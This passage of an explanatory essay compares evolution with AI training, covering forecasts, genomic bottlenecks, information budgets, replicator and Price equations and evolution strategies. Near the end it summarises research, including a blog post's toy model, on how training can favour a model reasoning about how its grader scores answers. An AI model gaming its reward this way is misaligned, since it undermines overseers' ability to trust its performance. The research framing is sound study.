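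The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematical concepts, and proving conjectures is only a means to that. AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, and they can measure whether a method works, for example by testing how well a new design predicts text it has not seen. Persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighbouring fields, could therefore advance AI research a great deal.

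Patel's new forecast relies less on premise 5 than it might seem. He still considers current models narrow and worse than people at almost everything. He says a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem cannot do his video editor's job. He expects the products of AI research, such as a better learning algorithm, to generalise and improve performance in many fields. AI systems would become general because earlier systems had found a better way to train them. That would close the gaps in their abilities without showing that RLVR produces general ability by itself.

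Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts much of the premise but rejects the conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within two or three years AI could automate research on pretraining, at least the choice of architecture and data. He expects this to make models much cheaper and experiments much easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

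A forecasting model gives some idea of how much the disagreement matters. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which researchers can test, from judging whether the measured result reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both kinds of judgement improve at the same rate, the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts is June 2027. If the hard-to-check kind improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The delay is only 20 months because AI progress accelerates in the model and the hard-to-check judgement never stops improving; a plateau would change the result far more.

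### Work that does not resemble an exam

The most serious difficulty for the shared-structure argument is that the tasks known to share structure may all be of one type. Mathematics problems and programming exercises are fully stated at the start and don't change while the model works on them, and a failed attempt does little harm. Under those conditions, a model can do well by breaking the problem into parts and checking each part.

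Much other work lacks the repeatable attempts, written descriptions or prompt feedback that exam-like problems offer. A negotiator's first offer changes what the other side will reveal, so the negotiator can't start over with a different one. A person carrying a tray through a crowd has to react within a fraction of a second to things that no text describes. The manager of a five-year project may learn that an early decision was wrong only after the circumstances that made it wrong have gone. Skill at exam-like problems might help with the planning in these jobs but contribute little to the other skills they require. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, models would be especially unlikely to transfer skills to work so different from exams.

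The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies a similar idea to whole jobs. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan predicts that people will be able to hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and that the remaining work will lie between those tasks and be hard to formalise but still essential.

Supporters can reply that developers will widen the training. They can build simulated workplaces, have models play the other side in a negotiation, and train robots in virtual rooms. Lambert reports that a surprising number of companies selling training environments and data have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. He says the average quality of their products is remarkably low but clearly fixable. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation only around 2040, nevertheless predicted in a debate hosted by Patel that AI would soon spread beyond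 text. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) records his prediction that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

However, a simulated customer may not behave like a real one, because its behavior depends on its designers' assumptions or on the model playing the part. If the simulation is wrong, the model being trained gets better at handling behavior that real customers don't show. ronbodkin quotes a writer, Tom Reed, who argues that for most fields other than programming, the necessary data will appear only once companies use AI throughout the economy. If so, training would still expand to new fields, but only as fast as businesses adopt AI.

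This reply also weakens the original argument, which held that general ability develops whatever the reward. If developers have to add social, physical and long-running tasks to the training, then the content of the objective matters, as Karpathy claimed. Evidence that a few added tasks improve many other abilities would answer this objection. An example would be a finding that practice at ten kinds of negotiation makes a model good at an eleventh kind and also at managing a team.

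### Where the predictions differ

The two views can agree that models will improve at whatever developers train them to do, so rapid progress on a directly trained skill supports neither. They disagree about what happens elsewhere:

| Situation | If general ability develops under either process | If different objectives produce lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains only on checkable tasks | Hard-to-check skills keep improving | Hard-to-check skills improve little or level off early |
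| A developer adds a new kind of task | The model needs less training for each new kind | Each new kind needs about as much training as the last |
| Systems with different objectives become more capable | Their strengths and weaknesses become more alike | Their strengths and weaknesses stay different |

The last row is also a reason to examine whether models' internal representations converge and whether their benchmark scores rise together. But language models all learn from much the same human text, so similarity among them is weak evidence about systems with different objectives. Comparing systems that share neither their objective nor their training data would be a stronger test.

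## The view that training data and inherited structure explain the difference

A third view is that what a system starts with and what it learns from matter more than whether natural selection or reinforcement learning shaped it, so the two are the wrong pair to compare. Animals also learn from reward during their lives, so reinforcement learning is not unique to AI. Current models acquire most of their knowledge from human text before reinforcement learning begins, though researchers dispute how much the later training adds. People who hold some version of this view disagree about much else, including whether human text is a good starting point.

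### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton gives experience the largest role. In his interview with Patel, he argued that psychologists have identified basic animal processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. An infant waves its hands and moves its eyes without any example of the correct movement to copy. Patel objected that people learn a great deal from each other. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to processes that people share with other animals. He said that "if we understood a squirrel", we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

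Part of the disagreement concerns what counts as imitation. In supervised learning, the method used in pretraining, the learner receives the correct output for each situation. A young hunter watching an elder sees the movements but not the commands that the elder's brain sends to the muscles. Karpathy agrees with Sutton on this point. He compares human learning from examples to reinforcement learning with a demonstration, where a model receives a problem with a worked solution and is then rewarded for solving the problem itself.

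*Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and colleagues, generalises Sutton's position. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. The choice of reward may hardly matter. A machine that sought only to collect round pebbles might eventually need to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. These abilities come from the demands of the environment, so the paper fits the third view despite its title. But the pebble collector is a thought experiment, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need.

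Silver and Sutton turned this into a programme for AI in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data is close to its limits in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own interaction. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of from a person's opinion of a proposed action. One of their examples still began with human data. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checker.

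### The exchange between Sutton and Karpathy

Karpathy disagrees with Sutton mainly about the starting point. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that improve with more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Karpathy accepts that language models fit this lesson badly, because people write the text, select the examples and design the reinforcement learning tasks. But he doubts that anyone has an algorithm that could learn about the whole world from experience alone.

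Karpathy questions two cases that seem to show such an algorithm is possible. AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, but Go is a closed world with fixed rules, and he calls it a harder version of tic-tac-toe. The second case is squirrels. He argues that much of what looks like learning in a young animal is maturation, in which the brain wires itself under genetic control, and that the remaining learning adjusts a system that is already powerful. Engineers can't rerun evolution to give a network the same head start, so he defends pretraining as the practical substitute.

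He went further in his October 2025 interview with Patel, suggesting that people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills and hardly at all for intellectual tasks. Sutton, by contrast, considers trial and error one of the basic processes of all animal learning.

Patel thought the comparison between pretraining and evolution failed because evolution supplies a way of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining supplies both, because a network that learns to predict text memorises facts and also develops procedures for recognising and continuing new patterns. He would like to keep these procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely on it too much.

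His evidence came from writing nanochat, a program that trains a small chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code. He had replaced a standard component for coordinating eight processors with his own version. The models he asked for help kept trying to restore the standard component, because almost all the code they were trained on used it. This is one programmer's report about the models of 2025, but the weakness he describes closely matches what was common in the training data. Rewarding models for working code does not favor the standard component over his.

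*Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025) argues that imitation and reinforcement learning differ only by degree. Predicting the next token resembles an episode of reinforcement learning that lasts one token, with a larger reward when the model gave the true token a higher probability. Patel also pointed out that natural selection produced agents that learn from reward and can choose to imitate, whereas developers first build an imitator and then use rewards to turn it into an agent. He argued that nobody could have trained a model from random weights to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because it would almost never have produced a correct answer to reward.

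Sutton later described language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that they had made excellent use of computation but would eventually be limited by what people have recorded. He added that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and had become enemies only in practice. He still objects that a deployed model's weights never change. He argues that the world is far larger than any mind or simulation, so an agent has to keep adjusting to the part it encounters. His co-founder Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Training it on artificial data would first require experts who already understood the problem, whereas the drone could gather the data by flying.

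The two men therefore disagree less than the titles of their interviews suggest. Karpathy holds his view with "double digit percent uncertainty" and thinks that developers might make models more like animals over time. They still disagree about whether a mind that starts from human text can develop beyond it.

### The two-loop picture

Patel's remark about evolution supplying a way of learning describes an arrangement with two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop is natural selection, which acts on genomes over many generations. The inner loop is within-lifetime learning, which acts on one brain. One turn of the outer loop goes as follows:

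1. A genome guides the growth of a brain. It determines the rough layout, the rules by which connections between neurons (synapses) change, and the innate rewards, such as the pleasure of eating or the pain of a burn.
2. The animal acts, senses what happens and receives innate rewards. Its synapses change according to the inherited rules.
3. What the animal has learned affects how many offspring it leaves.
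4. The offspring inherit its genome, with some variation, but not its altered synapses.
5. Genomes that built more successful learners become more common.

The inner loop can be written in two short formulas:

$$r_t=R_g(o_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+U_g(w_t,o_t,r_t)$$

Here *w* stands for the strengths of the synapses, *o* for what the animal senses, and *r* for the reward it feels at time *t*. The genome *g* supplies the reward function *R* and the learning rule *U*. The number of offspring appears in neither formula. An animal never learns directly from its reproductive success, which affects only the genomes of later generations.

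When Patel asked whether reward was too small a signal to teach an animal everything it needs, Sutton stressed that the learning rule also uses the observations *o*. An animal builds a model of what its actions lead to, and every sensation helps to correct that model. For distant goals, it can learn to predict its eventual success and treat a rise in the prediction as a reward, which researchers call temporal difference learning. For example, a chess player who captures a piece sees a better chance of winning, and this change in expectation reinforces the move long before the game ends.

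### Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution

A comparison with AI can line up the two loops in several ways. Karpathy matches pretraining with natural selection. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, compares the genome with the code that engineers write to train a network. His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The outer algorithm edits the player to improve it, and the inner algorithm is the player itself. The outer algorithm's code is like a genome because it specifies how to learn but contains no knowledge of the maze. All of training then corresponds to one animal's lifetime, and natural selection corresponds to researchers inventing and choosing designs, sometimes with an automated search.

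Patel suggested another comparison to Karpathy. A model can learn from text in its context without any change to its weights, as when it detects its own mistake and tries another approach. Training would be the outer loop and this in-context learning would be the inner loop.

| In animals | Karpathy's comparison | Byrnes's comparison | Patel's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Pretraining | Researchers' choice of designs | Training |
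| What the newborn inherits | The base model | The training code | The trained weights |
| Within-lifetime learning | Reinforcement learning | All of training | Learning within one context |
| What is lost at death | Nothing comparable | Weights, if developers start again | The context, when the session ends |

The choice affects how capability profiles are explained. If Byrnes is right, comparing natural selection with reinforcement learning means comparing the outer loop of one system with the inner loop of another. The proper counterpart to RLVR would be an animal's own learning from food and pain, and the counterpart to natural selection would be competition among AI designs. Karpathy's "commercial evolution", in which companies keep the versions that users prefer, fits this pairing better than his comparison of evolution with pretraining.

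Some writers had predicted that AI abilities would jump abruptly because human abilities did. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. The animals of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. Selection shifts the balance of genes slightly, and the next generation begins again. Once human culture could pass on what individuals had learned, an enormous amount of learning that would previously have been lost could accumulate. AI training has no loss on that scale to recover, because each update to a model's weights builds on the ones before.

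*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope sets too high a standard by requiring AI to repeat the mechanism of the human jump before the human case can count as evidence. This objection is fair for forecasts of sudden change, which could have several causes. It is weaker for capability profiles, because anyone who attributes a particular pattern of strengths to natural selection is already making a claim about mechanism.

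### Evolved reward functions

If selection works through innate rewards, those rewards should differ from reproductive success itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this with simulated animals in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Each animal lived on a small grid and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. A computer search, standing in for natural selection, tried many reward functions and kept those that produced the highest scores on a separate measure of fitness.

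In one experiment, the grid contained two boxes and fitness was the number of times an agent ate. The boxes stood in different corners for different agents, so no reward function could specify where to go. In one version of the world, the boxes held no food during the first half of an agent's life. The search favoured reward functions that rewarded opening boxes in itself. Agents with these rewards practised on empty boxes and were ready to eat when food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from until then.

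In another experiment, fitness depended only on avoiding hunger, but an agent could not eat while thirsty. The best reward functions penalized thirst too, and their agents achieved higher fitness than agents rewarded with the fitness score itself. The worlds were tiny and the search was not a realistic model of evolution, but the experiments show that an inner loop can serve an objective better by optimizing something else, and that the best substitute depends on the environment and on how the agent learns.

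The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks real brains rely on the same principle far more. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he adopts Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts with little useful content. The steering subsystem, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed and supplies reflexes and rewards. Survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything, so the steering subsystem provides intermediate rewards for things like play, exploration and company.

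One difficulty is that the genome cannot specify in advance what a person will learn about. In *Adam Marblestone* (2025), Marblestone gave Patel the example of spiders to explain Byrnes's solution. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing. Once the cortex has a concept of spiders, that concept helps to predict the flinch, and eventually the word "spider" is enough to cause unease. The genome has to specify only the flinch and the predictor, and learning connects them to the person's concepts. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of such predictors, for signals as different as tasting salt and talking to a friend.

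Songbirds provide some support. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and certain dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. Its reward depends on something learned and on the social situation. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the genome devoted most of its detail to steering. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so the variety of cells there does not establish that there are many different rewards. Marblestone himself says the theory's details are far from validated.

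### The genomic bottleneck

Patel's point that the genome is too small to specify every synapse has a more exact form in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

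$$10^{14}\times\log_2 10^{11}\approx 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

The human genome holds only about 6 × 10⁹ bits, so a list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit, even if every letter described the brain. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't apply to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Listing those synapses would take under 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits. Accordingly, the wiring is much the same from one worm to another.

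A larger brain has to grow from rules that apply to many neurons at once, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type". Such a rule can build a map-making circuit that works anywhere, but it can't store the location of a particular water hole. Marblestone and Patel add that reward functions are compact. Patel compares one to a single line of computer code, so a genome could hold a thousand of them in very little space.

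However, compression does not always favour learning. A reflex that makes a chick crouch under a hawk-shaped shadow is also compact, and it works from the first day. Karpathy suggested to Patel that selection favours learning for whatever changes too quickly for the genome to keep up with. A stable, simple problem would favour an instinct, while an unpredictable one would favour a general learner. The bottleneck rules out a long list of detailed instructions but allows both instincts and general learners.

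In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues built an artificial genomic bottleneck. They gave every neuron in a large network a short binary label and trained a much smaller "genomic" network to produce the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joined. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 has a million weights, but ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron, and a network with a few thousand weights can process a pair of labels. The small network cannot store a million separate values, so it must capture regularities among them.

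Several standard networks could be compressed in this way by a few orders of magnitude and still perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any further training. The compressed networks also adapted better to new tasks and data on complex problems, though not on simple ones. This is direct evidence that a bottleneck can favour generally useful structure, at least in networks that learn to classify images or play simple games.

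Whether models pass through a similar bottleneck depends on which of the alignments above is used. In Karpathy's, pretraining is "crappy evolution", and it can pass on a large amount of detailed knowledge because a base model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome. In Byrnes's alignment, the counterpart of the genome is the training code. The 8,000 lines of nanochat are far smaller than any animal's genome, so the knowledge has to come from the data.

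### Information budgets

The physicist David MacKay estimated how much information natural selection could supply in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. In each generation, the population doubles and then the fitter half survives.

When offspring differ from a single parent only by mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation, because keeping half the offspring amounts to answering one yes-or-no question. Recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, raises the gain to the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the number of relevant bits in the genome. The gain is larger because mixing creates wide variation in the number of good bits. If half the bits are good and mixing is thorough, the standard deviation is √*G*/2, and the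 fitter half of a bell-shaped distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. For a genome with 100 million relevant bits, the standard deviation is 5,000 and selection adds about 4,000 good bits in a generation.

A pass-or-fail attempt in RLVR supplies at most one bit. The exact limit depends on the probability of success *p*:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Chance of success | Most information from one attempt |
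|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

A result that was almost certain in advance provides little information. At a 1% success rate, all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Karpathy describes reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a model may write for minutes before it receives a single number as feedback.

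A reinforcement learning attempt of 10,000 tokens with a 50% success rate provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. For pretraining, Patel divided the storage capacity of Llama 3's 70 billion weights by its 15 trillion training tokens and got 0.07 bits per token, about 700 times as much. Both figures are upper limits, and the second measures how much the weights could store rather than how much they learned. In-context learning uses far more memory, about 320 kilobytes per token, which may be why a model can discuss a chapter in its context much more accurately than one from its training data.

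These figures suggest that natural selection and RLVR are both poor channels for detailed knowledge. An adult animal's knowledge must come mainly from its senses and a model's mainly from text, as the third view holds. The figures don't show that RLVR receives less information than natural selection does. A million attempts at even odds could provide a million bits, and MacKay's population would need about 250 generations to gain as much, which is more than 6,000 years for people. His model also favors selection, since it assumes that the good bits contribute independently and that half the offspring die because they have too few of them.

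### How much data people and models need

Models learn from far more data than people do. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take roughly 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. Patel similarly equates a model's training with tens of thousands of years of human experience. Michael Frank, a psychologist who studies how children learn language, estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than a child does. Patel gave a larger figure in June 2026, a million times as many examples, but he was comparing the learning of skills in general.

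Counting only words may exaggerate how much less data children receive than language models. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the text used for the largest language models. But most of that visual data is redundant, because one moment looks much like the next. Blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision cannot explain how children learn language from so few words.

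Models can learn from less text when the goal is only to learn language. The BabyLM Challenge invited researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the early teens. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the best entries did better on the challenge's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. The entries could train on the same text many times, which a child cannot do, and they had far less knowledge of the world than large models. Much of the data used to train large models therefore seems to teach them facts rather than grammar.

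Researchers disagree about why people learn so efficiently. Possible explanations include inherited structure, evolved rewards and the way people choose what to learn from. A commenter on Pope's post illustrates the last of these by comparing two ways to spend a week looking for a good AI experiment. One is to read papers in random order, at exactly one second per word. The other is to follow promising leads, stop to think and reread confusing passages. Almost anyone would learn more from the second, and pretraining resembles the first. Another commenter replied that choosing what to learn from would not yet help the AI systems of 2023, because predicting text was still a more efficient use of computation for them.

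### What the objective still decides

Marblestone's theory also offers a reply to the third view. He writes that humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts even though the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. He attributes the difference to innate rewards, which direct a human infant towards faces and voices and a young squirrel towards acorns. Those rewards exist because they helped ancestors reproduce. The objective of the outer loop therefore shapes the inherited structure, which then influences what data the animal collects.

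A similar reply applies to models, because text affects a network only when an objective turns it into changes in the weights. If developers trained a network on the whole internet only to recognise spam, the training would put little pressure on it to learn to prove theorems. Developers also decide which texts to include and which tasks to reward, and Patel describes the environments for reinforcement learning as "human furnished playgrounds". Since the same people choose both the data and the objective with the same aims, it is hard to treat the two as rival explanations.

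The squirrel is a weak test, though, because squirrels and people differ in brain size and upbringing as well as in rewards. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg reduced the difference in upbringing by raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua kept up with the boy on many tasks and at first surpassed him on some, but never learned to speak. Because the two were raised similarly, something inherited must explain the difference in speech. The experiment could not show whether that was an innate interest in speech, the layout of the brain or just the shape of the throat.

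Researchers can vary a model's rewards and its training text separately, by training copies of one base model with different rewards or by applying the same rewards to base models that learned from different texts. If the third view is right, changing the text should alter a model's capability profile more than changing the rewards does. Karpathy attributes models' improvement at chess to games that someone added to the pretraining data. This fits the prediction, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check whether the reward or anything else changed at the same time.

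## Does the search algorithm matter when the objective is the same?

Karpathy thinks the objective shapes a mind more than the learning algorithm does. If he is right, two algorithms that optimize the same reward from the same starting point should produce much the same capability profile. Nobody can test this by rerunning natural selection with an AI company's reward. But the mathematics of selection also describes some simple forms of learning from reward, and researchers have trained copies of one language model on identical tasks with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and with evolution strategies (ES), an algorithm loosely based on evolution.

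### The replicator equation in a learner with two actions

Suppose that a learner takes action A with probability *p* and action B otherwise, and that each action earns a reward of either 1 or 0. When A earns a reward, the learner raises *p* by a small fraction *α* of the remaining distance to 1. When B earns one, the learner lowers *p* by the same fraction of the distance to 0. Without a reward, *p* stays the same. If A earns a reward with probability *q*<sub>A</sub> and B with probability *q*<sub>B</sub>, the expected change in one round is

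$$\mathrm{E}[\Delta p]=p\,q_A\,\alpha(1-p)-(1-p)\,q_B\,\alpha p=\alpha\,p\,(q_A-\bar q)$$

where *q̄* = *p q*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*) *q*<sub>B</sub> is the learner's average chance of a reward. The right-hand side has the form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a variant spreads through a population. Action A is the variant, its chance of a reward is its fitness, and *α* stands where the formula for natural selection has 1/*w̄*. The economist John Cross studied this learning rule in 1973, and Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved its link to the replicator equation in 1997.

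Suppose the learner takes A 20% of the time, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 50%, and *α* is 0.1. The average chance of a reward is 0.58, so *p* rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.58) = 0.0064 in an average round. In any single round *p* can fall, because B also earns rewards.

Because the change is proportional to *p*, an action the learner never takes cannot become more common, however good it is. Mutation keeps supplying new variants in nature, but the plain replicator equation leaves it out.

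GRPO does not follow this rule exactly, because it changes the probabilities only indirectly, through a model's weights. In the simplest case, one weight sets *p* through an S-shaped logistic curve. Plain gradient learning then multiplies the replicator equation's change by a further *p*(1 − *p*), which is tiny when A is rare. If A always succeeds and B always fails, lowering *p* from 50% to 1% makes the expected change about 25 times smaller under the replicator equation and about 640 times smaller under plain gradient learning. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, reduces the factor of 640 to about 130. Gradient learning is therefore slower than selection to promote a rare success, even when the reward is the same.

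*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) extends the comparison to a full language model. It derives how one update in RLVR changes the probability *π* of a complete attempt *i* at a problem. Leaving out some detail, the result is

$$\Delta\pi_i=\eta\,\pi_i\,f_i+\text{noise}$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *f* plays the part of fitness. The paper calls this a stochastic, replicator-like equation. The noise comes from the random choice of training problems and of attempts, much as chance affects which animals survive in a small population.

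Unlike biological fitness, the fitness term adds up the advantages of all the attempts the model might make, including attempts at other problems, and weights each by how strongly learning from it would change the probability of attempt *i*. A poor attempt can therefore become more likely because it resembles good ones, whereas a gene gains nothing from the success of an unrelated gene that looks similar. Attempts affect each other in this way because a neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, which also lets it transfer skills between them.

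### The Price equation

The replicator equation follows the share of one variant. The population geneticist George Price published a more general equation in 1970, which follows the average value of any trait, such as body size:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is an individual's trait, *w* is its number of offspring, and Δ*z* is the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. The first term measures selection, which raises the average if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures imperfect transmission, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

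Suppose two birds with beaks 10 mm deep leave one chick each and two birds with beaks 12 mm deep leave three each. The average beak depth is 11 mm, the average number of chicks is two, and the covariance between depth and number of chicks is 1. Selection raises the average depth by the covariance divided by the average number of chicks, or 0.5 mm. If every chick's beak is 0.2 mm shallower than its parent's, the transmission term subtracts 0.2 mm, and the next generation averages 11.3 mm. When the trait is whether an individual carries a variant (1 or 0) and offspring always inherit it, the transmission term is zero and the covariance term becomes the replicator equation.

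The same calculation applies to a model's attempts. Suppose 40% of the attempts include a step that checks the answer, and that attempts succeed 60% of the time with a check and 40% of the time without one. Half of the successful attempts then include a check, so a learner that copied its successes perfectly would raise the share of attempts with a check from 40% to 50%.

A trait can covary with success without causing it. If a model writes "Let me think" more often before its better attempts, reward can make the phrase more common even though it contributes nothing. Biologists call the genetic version hitchhiking, in which a harmless or mildly harmful variant spreads because it sits near a useful one on the chromosome.

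Price's equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any kind of inheritance, but it cannot predict a trait's long-term course by itself. That also requires knowing how the covariance changes from one generation to the next and where new variation comes from. For a neural network, the transmission term would have to include all the side effects of changing shared weights, which are the hardest part to predict.

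### Trait Selection Decomposition

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures on a trait, and report verifying it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about which pressures produce undesirable traits with measurements.

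Like the Price equation, TSD accounts for the change in how common a trait is. That similarity alone does not show that van der Weij and colleagues based their framework on Price's.

TSD predicts that more varied training, with the total amount of computation fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments. A simple count illustrates why this is plausible. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 units of practice to divide equally among some environments. A local trick benefits only from practice in its own environment, while practising a general strategy in one environment is worth half as much in every other:

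| Number of environments | Practice behind each local trick | Effective practice behind the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 550 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 |

The general strategy also gets less practice as environments are added, but the reduction is far greater for each local trick. This reasoning supports the shared-structure argument for general ability, because breaking a problem into parts also works in many environments. It also implies a trade-off, since spreading the same computation over more tasks would weaken the specialised tricks behind a model's strongest abilities.

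*Physics of RL*, a blog post, explores a less welcome general strategy, which is to think about how the grader will score an answer and act accordingly. Its toy model divides a model's attempts in each environment into those that reason about reward and those that rely on local skill:

$$R=p\,S+(1-p)\,L$$

*R* is the expected reward, *p* is the probability of reasoning about reward, and *S* and *L* are the average rewards of the two kinds of attempt. The post compares the resulting dynamics to the replicator equation, except that *S* and *L* also improve with practice, each at its own rate, and practice in one environment can help in others.

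If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage and transfers better than local skills, adding environments acts like making the model learn that reasoning faster. Past a critical number of environments, reasoning about reward takes over. The rarer it is at the start, the larger that number is. The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another, with skills transferring mainly between similar ones. It appeared there even when reasoning about reward transferred no better than local skills.

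The author warns against taking the details seriously, since the model reduces a complicated tendency to a single number and assumes that learning local skills does not help the attempts that reason about reward. A commenter adds that arithmetic also works across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The prediction is about general strategies as a class and does not show which of them training will favour.

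### One step of an evolution strategy

These equations describe how reward affects behaviours that already vary, but not how an algorithm produces the variation. GRPO and ES produce it differently. GRPO keeps the weights fixed while the model makes several attempts at a problem, so the attempts differ only because the model picks its tokens partly at random. ES makes random changes to the weights.

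In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models, one step goes as follows:

1. The algorithm makes *N* copies of the model and adds small random noise to every weight of each copy.
2. Each copy answers the same training problems, always choosing its most probable next token, so that differences in score come only from the weights.
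3. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each copy's score and divides by the standard deviation, just as GRPO does with attempts.
4. It moves the original weights towards the noise of the copies that scored above average and away from the noise of those that scored below.

In symbols, the update rule is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad Z_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},\qquad R_i=R(\theta_t+\sigma\varepsilon_i)$$

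where *θ* is the list of weights, *ε* the noise, *σ* the size of the noise, *R* a copy's score, *Z* its standardised score and *α* the learning rate.

An invented example with four copies and two weights shows both the strength and the drawback of this approach. The first weight affects the score, and the second has no effect at all:

| Copy | Noise on the useful weight | Noise on the irrelevant weight | Score | Standardised score |
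|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −0.9 | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +1.2 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| 3 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −1.34 |

Multiplying each noise value by the standardised score and averaging gives +0.69 for the useful weight and −0.36 for the irrelevant one. The useful weight moves in the right direction, but the irrelevant weight also moves, because its noise happened to be negative in the best copy. Over many steps, the useful weight keeps moving in the right direction while the irrelevant one drifts at random. A language model has billions of weights, and at any moment nearly all of them are close to irrelevant to the task.

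### One model trained both ways

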